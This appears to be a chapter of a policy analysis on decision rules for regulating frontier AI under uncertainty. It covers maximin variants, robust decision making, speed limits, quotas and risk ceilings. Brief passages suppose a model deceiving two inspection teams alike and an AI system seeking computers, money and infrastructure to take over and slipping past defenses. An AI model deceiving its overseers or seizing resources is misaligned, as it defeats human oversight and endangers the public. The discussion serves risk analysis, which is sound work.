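Catastrophic precaution uses a probability only to decide whether a threat is plausible enough to act on. A regulator who can defend a range, such as a 1 to 30 percent chance that AI is dangerous, has more information than that test requires. Under some rules, the regulator scores each option at the ends of the range. Under others, the regulator looks for a policy that works at every probability in the range.

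### Worst-case expected value

An option's worst-case expected value is its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities considered credible. The regulator chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which basic requirements on choices lead to this rule.

All three options in the standing example do worse if AI is dangerous, so each has its lowest expected value when the probability of danger is at the top of its range.

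| Option | Lowest expected value, range of 1–30% | Lowest expected value, range of 1–70% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | −230 | −670 |
| License and pace | 38 | −18 |
| Pause | −3 | −7 |

The rule selects licensing for the first range and the pause for the second. The bottom of the range makes no difference here, since the rule would also select the pause for a range of 69 to 70 percent. The rule becomes maximin when the range is 0 to 100 percent, and expected value when the range is a single number.

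The policy the rule selects therefore depends heavily on whose estimates count as credible. Three quarters of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 1 percent or less, and if the range stopped there, the rule would select proceeding. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates reached 12 percent, and the rule would select licensing if the range ended there or at Irving's 50 percent, taken at face value. But if a 50 percent forecast already assumes that governments will prevent a fifth of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, the chance of danger without restraint is 62.5 percent, and the rule selects the pause. One forecaster at the top of the range can therefore decide the policy, and a regulator who wants to exclude that forecaster needs a reason other than disliking the result.

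Options that do better when AI is dangerous have their lowest expected value at the bottom of the range. The defense program, worth −200 if AI is safe and +100 if it is dangerous, has an expected value of −197 at the bottom of a range of 1 to 70 percent. At 70 percent it would be worth 10, more than any other option. The rule rejects the program on the assumption that AI is almost certainly safe and rejects licensing on the assumption that AI is probably dangerous, though nobody could believe both at once. A defender would say that the regulator believes neither and is only checking how badly each option could do.

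Many people choose this way. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes the classic experiment, in which one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds both colors in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. Worst-case expected value explains this preference. If the prize is $100, a bet on the first urn is worth $50, while a bet on either color from the second could be worth almost nothing. No single probability can explain it, because someone who thinks the second urn has fewer red balls than blue should be glad to bet on blue from it.

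Farber, a legal scholar, accepts that this can be irrational in a laboratory, where people know exactly what the urns may contain. But outside the laboratory, two models with completely different implications are a sign that nobody understands the situation, and both may be wrong. The urn might contain green balls, for example, or the promised prize might never arrive. This is a good reason for caution about AI, where even the list of possible outcomes is in doubt. The same reason for caution applies to a long worldwide pause, which no one has tried.

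A more flexible approach, named after the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, weights each candidate probability by how believable it is and adds a penalty for uncertainty about which one is right. A regulator could use it to give Irving's estimate some influence without basing the whole decision on it. But someone has to supply the weights, and Farber thinks the approach fits best when the decision-maker knows all the possible models and is unsure only which is correct.

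### Weighting the worst and best cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a chooser should consider an option's best outcome as well as its worst. The Hurwicz rule gives the worst outcome a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the best outcome the remaining weight:

score of an option = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

In the running example, every option has its worst outcome if AI is dangerous and its best if AI is safe. The scores are therefore the expected values from the first section, with *p* replaced by α, the weight on the worst case. Proceeding scores highest if α is below about 2.1 percent, the pause if α is above about 61.5 percent, and licensing in between. Even a very optimistic regulator would reject proceeding, and only a fairly pessimistic one would choose the pause.

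Farber favors a version that weights the lowest and highest expected values over a range of probabilities instead of the worst and best outcomes. With a range of 1 to 70 percent, the expected value of licensing runs from −18 to 78.6 and that of the pause from −7 to −0.1. The regulator then chooses the pause only if α, the weight on the lowest value, is above about 88 percent. Worst-case expected value sets α at 100 percent and so leads to the pause, but putting more than about 12 percent of the weight on the highest value changes the choice to licensing.

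Unlike maximin, these rules respond to very large benefits. If safe AI were worth 10,000 under proceeding and 8,000 under licensing, the Hurwicz rule would select proceeding until the weight on the worst case reached about 68 percent, and it would select a pause only if that weight were more than 99 percent. Two people could therefore agree on α but disagree about policy because one expects enormous gains from AI and the other expects modest ones.

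An official who cannot defend a probability may find it no easier to defend an α. Farber answers that α expresses an attitude, which elected and appointed officials are supposed to supply. They would have to say which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. Legislators and journalists could follow that argument more easily than one about probability distributions. This is an advantage, but choosing the best and worst cases brings back the problem of deciding what is plausible. The original rule also ignores all outcomes between the extremes. Farber mentions a variant that gives some weight to the expected value of those outcomes, but it requires knowing their probabilities reasonably well.

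### Breakeven analysis

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision without any special rule. Breakeven analysis involves finding the point at which the decision would change and checking whether the true value could lie on the other side. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth having even at the bottom of the range, so a more precise estimate of the benefits is unnecessary. He also imagines a new technology with costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, which it would be a mistake to ban for the same reason.

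The breakeven points in the standing example are 2.1 and 61.5 percent. A regulator who is confident that the chance of danger lies between 5 and 40 percent can choose licensing without a more precise estimate. The experts' range of 0.25 to 12 percent is less helpful because it includes the lower breakeven point, but it rules out the pause.

Breakeven analysis cannot help when the ranges for both costs and benefits are enormous. Sunstein's example is a technology whose costs run from zero to $900 billion or much more, including human extinction, and whose benefits run from zero to perhaps $2 trillion. Anyone who rejects all the published estimates for frontier AI faces similarly wide ranges. The method then only identifies what people would have to find out, such as whether licensing would hold the loss to 60.

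### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed robust decision making for problems in which analysts can describe many possible futures but cannot say which is likely. As Farber explains, analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, to see how each candidate policy performs. They then use statistics to find the conditions under which the better policies fail, redesign the policies to cope with those conditions, and run the model again. After several rounds, decision-makers have a policy that works in most of the futures and a list of those in which it still fails.

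This resembles the stress tests that regulators run on banks, except that the analysts also test favorable conditions, compare many strategies and revise them as they go. The climate study by Rennels and colleagues is a large example, and Gan's study of how AI companies should divide their computing power begins in a similar way.

The standing example can show what the later rounds add. Licensing is worth −60 in the dangerous state only if inspectors catch dangerous models. Suppose that whenever they miss one, the outcome is the full catastrophe, worth −1,000. The second column of the table shows how often they can miss before a pause has the higher expected value. At a 50 percent chance of danger, a pause does better if they miss more than 3 percent of the time. The analysts therefore add a second, independent team of inspectors, which reduces the benefits of safe AI by 5 points, and test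 the plan again.

| Chance of danger | Highest tolerable miss rate, one team | Highest tolerable miss rate per team, two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 82% |
| 30% | 15% | 36% |
| 50% | 3% | 16% |

The revised plan tolerates much weaker inspection, but the calculation depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes. If a model can deceive both teams in the same way, the second team adds cost but no protection. In the next round, analysts would look for a remedy, perhaps an automatic halt when the teams disagree or when models pass a level of ability that neither team knows how to test.

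A regulator using this method must still decide how well a policy must perform and how many failures to accept. The method also requires a model that predicts outcomes from assumptions, and nobody has a trustworthy one for loss of control to AI. An error in the model can affect every simulated future, however many are run. The share of simulated futures in which a policy succeeds is not its probability of success, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate.

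### Resilience as a robust policy

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy meant to be robust in this sense in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, like electricity or the internet, but they recognize that others expect superintelligence that nobody can control. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, doing so concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They therefore want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

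Some of their measures would help whichever forecast is right. These include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help adopting AI for defenders, such as the people who secure software. But they also favor competition and the open release of models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Resilience depends on people still being able to recover. A city can rebuild after a cyberattack and prepare better for the next one, but an irreversible loss of control leaves no chance to try again. Suppose resilience measures lower the payoff by 5 points and halve the loss from a catastrophe under proceeding, from −1,000 to −500. Proceeding with them is then better than licensing as long as the chance of danger is below about 3.3 percent, compared with 2.1 percent without them. If the measures don't reduce the loss from a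 catastrophe, the threshold falls to about 1.6 percent, because they still lower the payoff.

The reply is weaker if resilience also makes a loss of control less likely. An AI system that tried to take over would need computers, money and access to infrastructure, and better security would make all of these harder to get. Nobody knows how much harder, and a sufficiently capable system might get past defenses that would stop any human attacker. Most resilience measures are also compatible with licensing, so the case for adding them to limits on development is stronger than the case for using them instead of limits.

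### Guidance for US agencies

Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is American agencies' standard guide to weighing the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. Under a short passage in the 2003 version, an agency facing uncertainty too great to quantify may present several plausible scenarios without probabilities, along with any information that might suggest which is most likely, and should consider more research if the uncertainty affects the conclusion. Farber complains that the passage does not explain how to construct or use the scenarios.

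Farber proposes new guidance modeled on federal guidelines for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know. It would refer agencies to particular techniques, including weighted best and worst cases and robust decision making. No particular technique would be required, but agencies would have to explain their choice. Agencies could also share standard scenarios, as climate scientists do, so that people could compare the results for different regulations.

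Phillips-Robins instead wants agencies to begin with a quantified cost–benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins's draft amendment to Circular A-4 would also require a convincing case in words, because calculations about extreme risks can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the results depend heavily on whether the probability distribution has a fat tail. Climate scientists give a 90 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more warming than that. Under a normal bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely. With a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with fat enough tails, standard assumptions can make the expected loss infinite. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss, but the answer then depends on the cap they choose.

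The calculation can also become fanatical, meaning that a tiny chance of an immense loss outweighs everything else. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at at least $600 trillion. At that figure, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million, so an unsupported claim of extinction risk could justify stopping a large project. Phillips-Robins answers that the more extravagant the claimed effect of a policy, the less people should trust the estimate behind it.

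Circular A-4 covers only formal rulemaking, so Phillips-Robins adds two proposals with wider reach. The first is a set of nonbinding principles that would encourage every agency to keep a register of extreme risks and direct it not to ignore a risk merely because its probability is below an arbitrary cutoff. The second is an executive order that would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work, with expert estimates of those risks and proposals for reducing them.

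The Office of Management and Budget revised the circular in November 2023. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of January 31, 2025, directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft revision for the office, confirms that the government rescinded the revision that month. The passage that Farber criticized is therefore current guidance again.

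Other changes may matter more than the wording. The same order's ten-for-one rule requires an agency proposing a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the administration has in effect replaced the cost–benefit test for new rules with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. That comparison gives little weight to the value of preventing a catastrophe, however an agency estimates it.

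### The case for ordinary cost–benefit analysis

Special rules may be unnecessary if ordinary methods already support much more protection. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary methods do, even if the government counts only people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war). From these, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

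They expect a package of measures against all three dangers to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- The reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
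- Discounting that sum by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious, and under them the package breaks even if it reduces the danger by about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with a standard value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

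The calculation is persuasive about the package as a whole, much of which would pay for itself by preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, but it is much less informative about frontier AI. The AI measures are up to $10 billion of research into safety and governance, and the package includes neither a pause nor licensing. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the policies that could burden people now alive, since it might deprive them of cures and better products.

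Their method can still be applied to a pause. If the danger from AI is constant over time, Ord's estimate of 10 percent a century is about 1 percent a decade. A ten-year pause that removed all of this danger would be worth about $6.8 trillion to Americans on the cautious figures, so it would pass the test if it cost them less than that. With Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent in the next decade, the limit would be about $65 trillion. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis therefore makes a strong case for cheap precautions, which pass on almost any estimate. For an expensive precaution, the result depends on which probability the regulator accepts, and disagreement about those probabilities is what led people to look for other rules.

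### Turning scenarios into insurers' estimates

Regulators could also try to improve the estimates themselves. *Dark Speculation* proposes separating the people who imagine catastrophes from the people who put numbers on them. A public or private agency would write a detailed story of a disaster caused by AI. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate its likelihood and cost. The agency would then combine their figures with evidence from real incidents, publish the story and the results, and start again with a new story.

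The template is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government once asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the bomb's size and the wind direction. Although no such attack had happened, these details gave underwriters a definite event to price, whereas "an AI catastrophe" could mean almost anything.

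*Dark Speculation* also calculates what analysts miss if they rely on past events. Write λ for how often the underwriters expect a certain kind of imagined disaster, ξ for its average cost, and π for the chance that an analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate of expected losses is then too low by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, if a disaster costing $500 billion is likely to occur once a century and the analyst has a 40 percent chance of thinking of it, the estimate is too low by an average of $3 billion a year. The analyst also understates how widely losses could vary. The gap is largest in the early rounds and shrinks if outside analysts become better at imagining disasters on their own.

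The formula measures the analyst only against the underwriters, and if they are wrong about a disaster that has never happened, no claims will come in to correct them. *Dark Speculation* allows for such errors but assumes that they average out to zero, which is doubtful if underwriters share blind spots. The calculation also omits disasters that nobody imagines, and a long list of priced scenarios could make a regulator overconfident that the list is complete.

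Insurers' experience is most relevant to large but limited disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Insurers can estimate property damage and medical bills, and later events may show whether they were roughly right. They have no comparable experience of pricing human extinction. A regulator could use their figures to decide how much protection to require against limited disasters, but the range of probabilities for extinction would stay almost as wide as before.

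## Speed limits and risk ceilings designed for worst-case guarantees

A regulator that decides to control the pace of AI development still has to write rules for developers who know more about their models than it does and have more to gain from building them. Economists have begun to use worst-case reasoning to design these rules, looking for restrictions whose results hold whatever developers learn, or however little safety research achieves.

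### A quota for a better-informed developer

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models one developer and one regulator. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and both sides start with the same estimate of the probability that it is harmful. The developer raises the technology's level step by step, for example by training larger models, and privately learns about the danger along the way. It can stop at any level but cannot go back, because the knowledge of how to build the technology remains. At any given probability of harm, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would bear most of the damage.

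The regulator can tax or subsidize development but does not know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore apply maximin to the developer's learning rather than to the danger of AI, and judge each tax schedule by its result under the learning process that is worst for the regulator. The best schedule charges a fixed fee to start, adds no further tax up to a set level, and forbids development beyond that level.

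The standing example shows the purpose of the quota. Suppose the only options are to proceed or pause. The developer values safe AI as much as the public does but bears only a tenth of any harm, so if AI is dangerous, proceeding is worth −100 to the developer and −1,000 to the public. The developer will therefore proceed if the chance of danger is below about 50 percent, although the public gains only if it is below about 9 percent. News bad enough to make the developer stop would also make the regulator want to stop, so the regulator has no reason to interfere with a decision to stop.

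The problem arises when test results are only mildly reassuring. Suppose both sides initially put the chance of danger at 60 percent, which is too high for the developer to proceed. The developer then runs a test that catches a third of dangerous systems and passes every safe one. If the system passes, the chance of danger falls to 50 percent, just low enough for the developer to go ahead.

| What happens | Probability | Value to the public |
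|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, the test catches it and the developer stops | 20% | −10 |
| AI is dangerous, it passes and the developer proceeds | 40% | −1,000 |
| AI is safe, it passes and the developer proceeds | 40% | +100 |

The public's expected result is −362, compared with −6 if the developer had never run the test. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of learning "weak optimism". Bad news could arrive at any level of development, and each stretch without it makes the developer just hopeful enough to continue. They show that this is the worst case when a regulator does nothing or relies on a tax that rises steadily with development. It is also a natural way to learn about a technology whose main danger is a rare disaster. Without a quota, the public's losses can grow without limit.

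The proof that a fee and a quota give the best guarantee has three steps:

1. The developer might learn nothing. In that case, the regulator can do no better than allow the level with the highest combined value to developer and public, and collect the developer's expected gain as a fee. No schedule can guarantee more than this.
2. A quota at that level, with that fee, achieves this result when the developer learns nothing.
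3. If the developer does learn, the regulator does at least as well. Either the developer reaches the quota anyway, or it stops early, which the more cautious regulator also prefers to carrying on to the quota.

The fee is the least convincing part of the rule for frontier AI. The model treats revenue as compensation for harm, which allows a higher quota than the public would otherwise want, but no payment could compensate for extinction. If revenue counts for less, the best quota moves towards the level the public would choose without it.

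A quota also stops developers who have strong evidence that their technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in the worst case, no tax schedule reliably separates these developers from weakly optimistic ones. A regulator that gathers its own evidence can do better by raising or lowering the quota as its beliefs change. They compare the quota to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products within limits before the usual rules apply. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up financial technology sandboxes, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI.

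### Speed limits when waiting also brings evidence

In the 2024 model, the developer learns only by developing. But some harms take time to appear, even if nobody scales the technology up further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore adds learning by waiting. Both scaling up and waiting provide evidence, but scaling up risks an irreversible mistake and waiting delays the benefits.

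The resulting rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets a maximum level of technology, charges nothing below it and imposes a prohibitive penalty above it. The maximum is the level the regulator would choose for that period if it ran development itself with only the evidence it has. For example, it might allow models trained with up to twice today's computing power this year, and plan to raise the limit to four times today's level next year if no serious problems appear. If problems do appear, the limit stays at twice today's level.

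The guarantee holds for a range of developer motives as well as for whatever the developer knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume only that the developer is at least as willing to take risks as the public, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The proof again begins with an upper bound. Because the developer might know exactly what the regulator knows, no rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator's own best plan. The harder step is showing that a better-informed developer, free to move below the limit, never leaves the public worse off than that plan would.

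Such a developer may go slower than the limit because it has learned something bad, or because it wants to be able to stop later if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when going slower benefits the developer, it also benefits the public by at least a fixed proportion of the developer's gain. In the example above, with a 60 percent chance of danger, stopping rather than proceeding gains the developer about 19 points and the public 554. The regulator can therefore let the developer choose its own speed below the limit.

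Other rules can offer the same guarantee, including some that reward developers for reaching the limit. But once development is under way, the regulator would want to withdraw that reward so that the developer would be more willing to stop if it found a problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, an adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. This is useful because a developer who expects a rule to change may behave differently from the start to influence the change. The proof assumes a regulator who always pursues the public interest, so it does not show that a speed limit would survive lobbying or a change of government.

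The results still hold if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. In that version, a dangerous technology has some chance of becoming safe in each period, and the chance is no greater at higher levels of development. This gives the regulator another reason to set a low limit early.

### The regulator's own probability of danger

The worst case in these models covers what the developer might learn and want, but not the chance that AI is dangerous. The regulator sets the speed limit by maximizing expected value, using its own probability of danger and expectations about future evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in a regulator who trusts probabilities about its own learning but assumes the worst about the developer's.

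Two regulators could therefore both adopt an adaptive speed limit and follow opposite policies. Suppose again that proceeding and pausing are the only options, and that no further evidence is likely to arrive. A regulator who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent would set a limit so high that it never restricted anyone, while one who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent would allow no further development. Each limit would have the best worst-case guarantee under its regulator's estimate.

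The theorems are therefore more useful for choosing the form of a restriction than for deciding whether to have one. They support a hard limit that moves with public evidence over a tax on development, and they give a reason not to loosen the limit merely because a developer is confident. A regulator with only a range of probabilities would still need one of the rules from the previous section to set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the limits should be or how to enforce them. Writing in June 2026, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because people had since learned a great deal from stronger models, and those models had not caused significant harm.

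### How monthly risk adds up

A speed limit restricts the technology itself, while a risk ceiling restricts the hazard, meaning the monthly chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator can promise both that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind schedule. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

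Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is:

1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>

A monthly limit that sounds strict can allow a large total risk. A hazard of 1 percent a month for 18 months gives a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.18 and a probability of about 16.5 percent. If three companies each create that hazard over the same period, *H* is 0.54 and the probability is about 42 percent.

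Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of running a model that already exists, and it builds up as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how fast.

Slowing down can therefore increase the total danger if nobody uses the extra time well. Suppose that developers take ten months to reach a certain level, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2. The state hazard adds up to 0.2, so the cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. If they take twenty months instead, the state hazard adds up to 0.4, the step hazard is still 0.2, and the chance rises to 45 percent. During a pause, only the state hazard accumulates.

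Delay helps when safety research makes later models less dangerous. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces all later hazard from both running and building models.

### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

Gan applies the model to a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, and computing power doubles every six months. As in Gan's study of how AI companies should divide their computing power, full speed carries a 75 percent risk of losing control of AI, and 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

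The danger is concentrated near the end. Even with the safety knowledge gained at full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the finish, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. (A hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.2 for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.)

The regulator promises that the hazard from the three leading companies combined will stay below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each company. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that the companies keep their lead over a rival.

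Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard in half about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months in total. The minimum time can also be written as a formula, where *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumption:

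minimum months = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ÷ (0.236 × *a*)

The 0.236 is the most that research can reduce the logarithm of the hazard in a month. The formula gives 17.2 months when *a* = 1, which fits within the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay), but about 34 months when *a* = 0.5, which is too long. The two promises are compatible only if *a* is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

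This result holds for every possible policy because no order of work can produce the necessary knowledge faster. In Gan's model, raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 100 percent makes the research only 2.74 times as fast, because half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and computing power brings diminishing returns for the rest.

A regulator who cannot rule out near-zero productivity cannot guarantee both meeting the deadline and staying under a ceiling set below the final model's unprotected hazard. Gan's approach, like the rules that use ranges of probability, needs a limit on how bad things could be, which someone has to defend.

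### Learning first, then replaying development

The calculation behind the 0.57 test leaves no computing power for developing AI, so passing the test does not mean both promises can be kept. Gan therefore constructs a policy that keeps both. For the first 12 months, developers stop improving capabilities and put all their computing power into safety research, and then they follow the original development schedule exactly one year late.

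Developers' total computing power quadruples during the year of learning, so in the second stage they can repeat the original capability research with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. They put the other 87.5 percent into safety research until the final model is ready at month 30.

This policy meets both guarantees if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can meet both. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent under this policy and 75 percent at full speed. At 0.69 times that productivity, the chance under the policy rises to 8 percent. Comparing this 8 percent with the 75 percent probably understates the policy's benefit, since less productive research would also make full speed more dangerous.

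Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the total loss is modest because most of the five-year value comes later, when there is far more computing power and the models are better.

A regulator who can rule out productivity below the assumed level can choose a version with a smaller loss. Under it, developers spend 7.5 months on safety research alone, then give customers 39 percent of computing power while they catch up. The five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent, although customers still lose about half the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

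The least realistic part of the plan is Gan's assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rules are. Companies with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth. Without that growth, capability research would still take half of all computing power during the second stage, leaving much less for safety.

In the model's baseline scenario, a year-long pause devoted partly to safety research works best at the very beginning, when it would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. After about month 16 or 17, such a pause increases the danger, because the existing models are already hazardous and most of the development that the research could make safer is over. Waiting for alarming models before pausing would therefore do badly under these assumptions.

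Later pauses look better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become outdated. If productivity triples during the period and half of all early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start the pause is around month nine. Starting then is only slightly better than starting immediately, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent.

### Where the inputs come from

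Gan's scenario relies on judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. These judgments include the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three leading companies and the year that a rival would need to catch up. The AI Futures Project also judged that having outside experts assess each company's risk, and capping that risk by law, would reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent.

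Gan used that last judgment to estimate how productive safety research is. He treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share of a fixed amount of computing power. To produce that fall, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. No experiment supports this figure, so a finding that safety research must be "0.57 times as productive as assumed" is no more reliable than one group's opinion and Gan's interpretation of it.

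The table shows the required productivity under other assumptions. A value above 1 means safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

| Scenario | Needed by any policy | Needed by learning first, then replaying |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5%, with a proportionally lower ceiling | 0.57 | 0.69 |
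| Safety research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of safety knowledge stops working on later models | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The most damaging possibility is that lessons from today's models will not apply to later ones, in which case learning first fails even at the assumed productivity. A slower 36-month scenario makes the promises easier to keep but raises the share of five-year services lost to the policy to 43 percent, because customers wait until month 48.

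In the third row, the requirement stays the same despite the lower danger because the ceiling falls too. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the ceiling is 0.0102 a month instead of 0.0492. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the final model would be only about 12 times too dangerous, and the minimum productivity for any policy would fall to about 0.35. So people who disagree about the size of the danger could agree about whether a plan is feasible, but only if they also agree to make the ceiling stricter as the estimated danger falls.

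### Fixing the risk or fixing the computing shares

A regulator could specify how developers divide their computing power instead of setting a risk ceiling. Compute floors, for example, set minimum shares for customers and safety research, which leaves less for capability research. Under rules like this, the productivity of safety research affects the risk but not when new capabilities arrive. Under a ceiling, the monthly hazard is fixed, and the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is.

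Gan compares these rules when safety research is as productive as assumed and when it is only a quarter as productive. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in both cases. The pause lasts 12 months, begins early, and moves computing power from capability research to safety research.

| Rule | Risk and longest delay, productivity as assumed | Risk and longest delay, a quarter of that productivity |
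|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, with developers slowing only when they reach it | 64.5%, 12 months | 95.1%, 52 months |
| Compute floors (25% safety, 7.7% capability research) | 16.4%, 12 months | 59.7%, 12 months |
| Pause with extra safety research | About 20%, 12 months | 54.5%, 12 months |

The ceiling does badly because developers in this version run at full speed until about month 13 before slowing down. They spend the following months close to the legal maximum, and the risk accumulates. A developer that learns first and then replays development meets the same ceiling and deadline with a 2 percent risk. Two companies could therefore both obey the law even though one was about thirty times as likely as the other to cause a catastrophe.

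On its own, a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months guarantees only that total risk stays below about 77 percent. Gan suggests that limiting cumulative hazard would control total risk directly. For example, a limit of 0.1 over the whole period would keep the probability of catastrophe below about 9.5 percent, though the limit would still have to be compatible with the same deadline.

Compute floors can fail too. If safety research achieved nothing, they would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because developers would spend longer running dangerous models. An early pause would still lower the risk by almost 5 points in that case, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and developers would later pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. Many people fear that it would,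 because a burst of progress after a pause would leave no time to notice problems.

Safety research can avoid delaying development if customers give up the computing power for it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that this could reduce the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with the lower estimate. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months. Most of the extra safety work should come early, when it protects more of the later development and customers get less value from the same share of computing power. At that budget, also cutting capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

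The fairest source of computing power depends partly on what happens when development ends. If customers can immediately use everything that capability research no longer needs, delay deprives them of a lot, and they lose less overall when the computing power is taken from them. If they cannot, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers' share after development ends is about 63.5 percent.

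The two approaches also differ in how they would be enforced. To apply a ceiling, outside assessors would have to judge whether a company's monthly chance of causing a catastrophe is above or below 1.6 percent, and disputes over much longer-term estimates suggest that they would rarely agree. Computing power is easier to observe, and inspectors can tell whether a data center is training models or serving customers. But they would find it much harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, and some work is both. A company could meet a 25 percent floor for safety research partly by relabeling projects it had already planned.

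## The benefits lost by waiting

In the running example, a pause leaves the world roughly as it is today if AI is safe. About 170,000 people die every day in that world, mostly from diseases and the effects of aging. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a pause would also have a terrible outcome, and a regulator who ranks options by their worst outcomes would have to count that outcome.

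The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He concludes that people now alive might rationally accept a high risk of catastrophe to get it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

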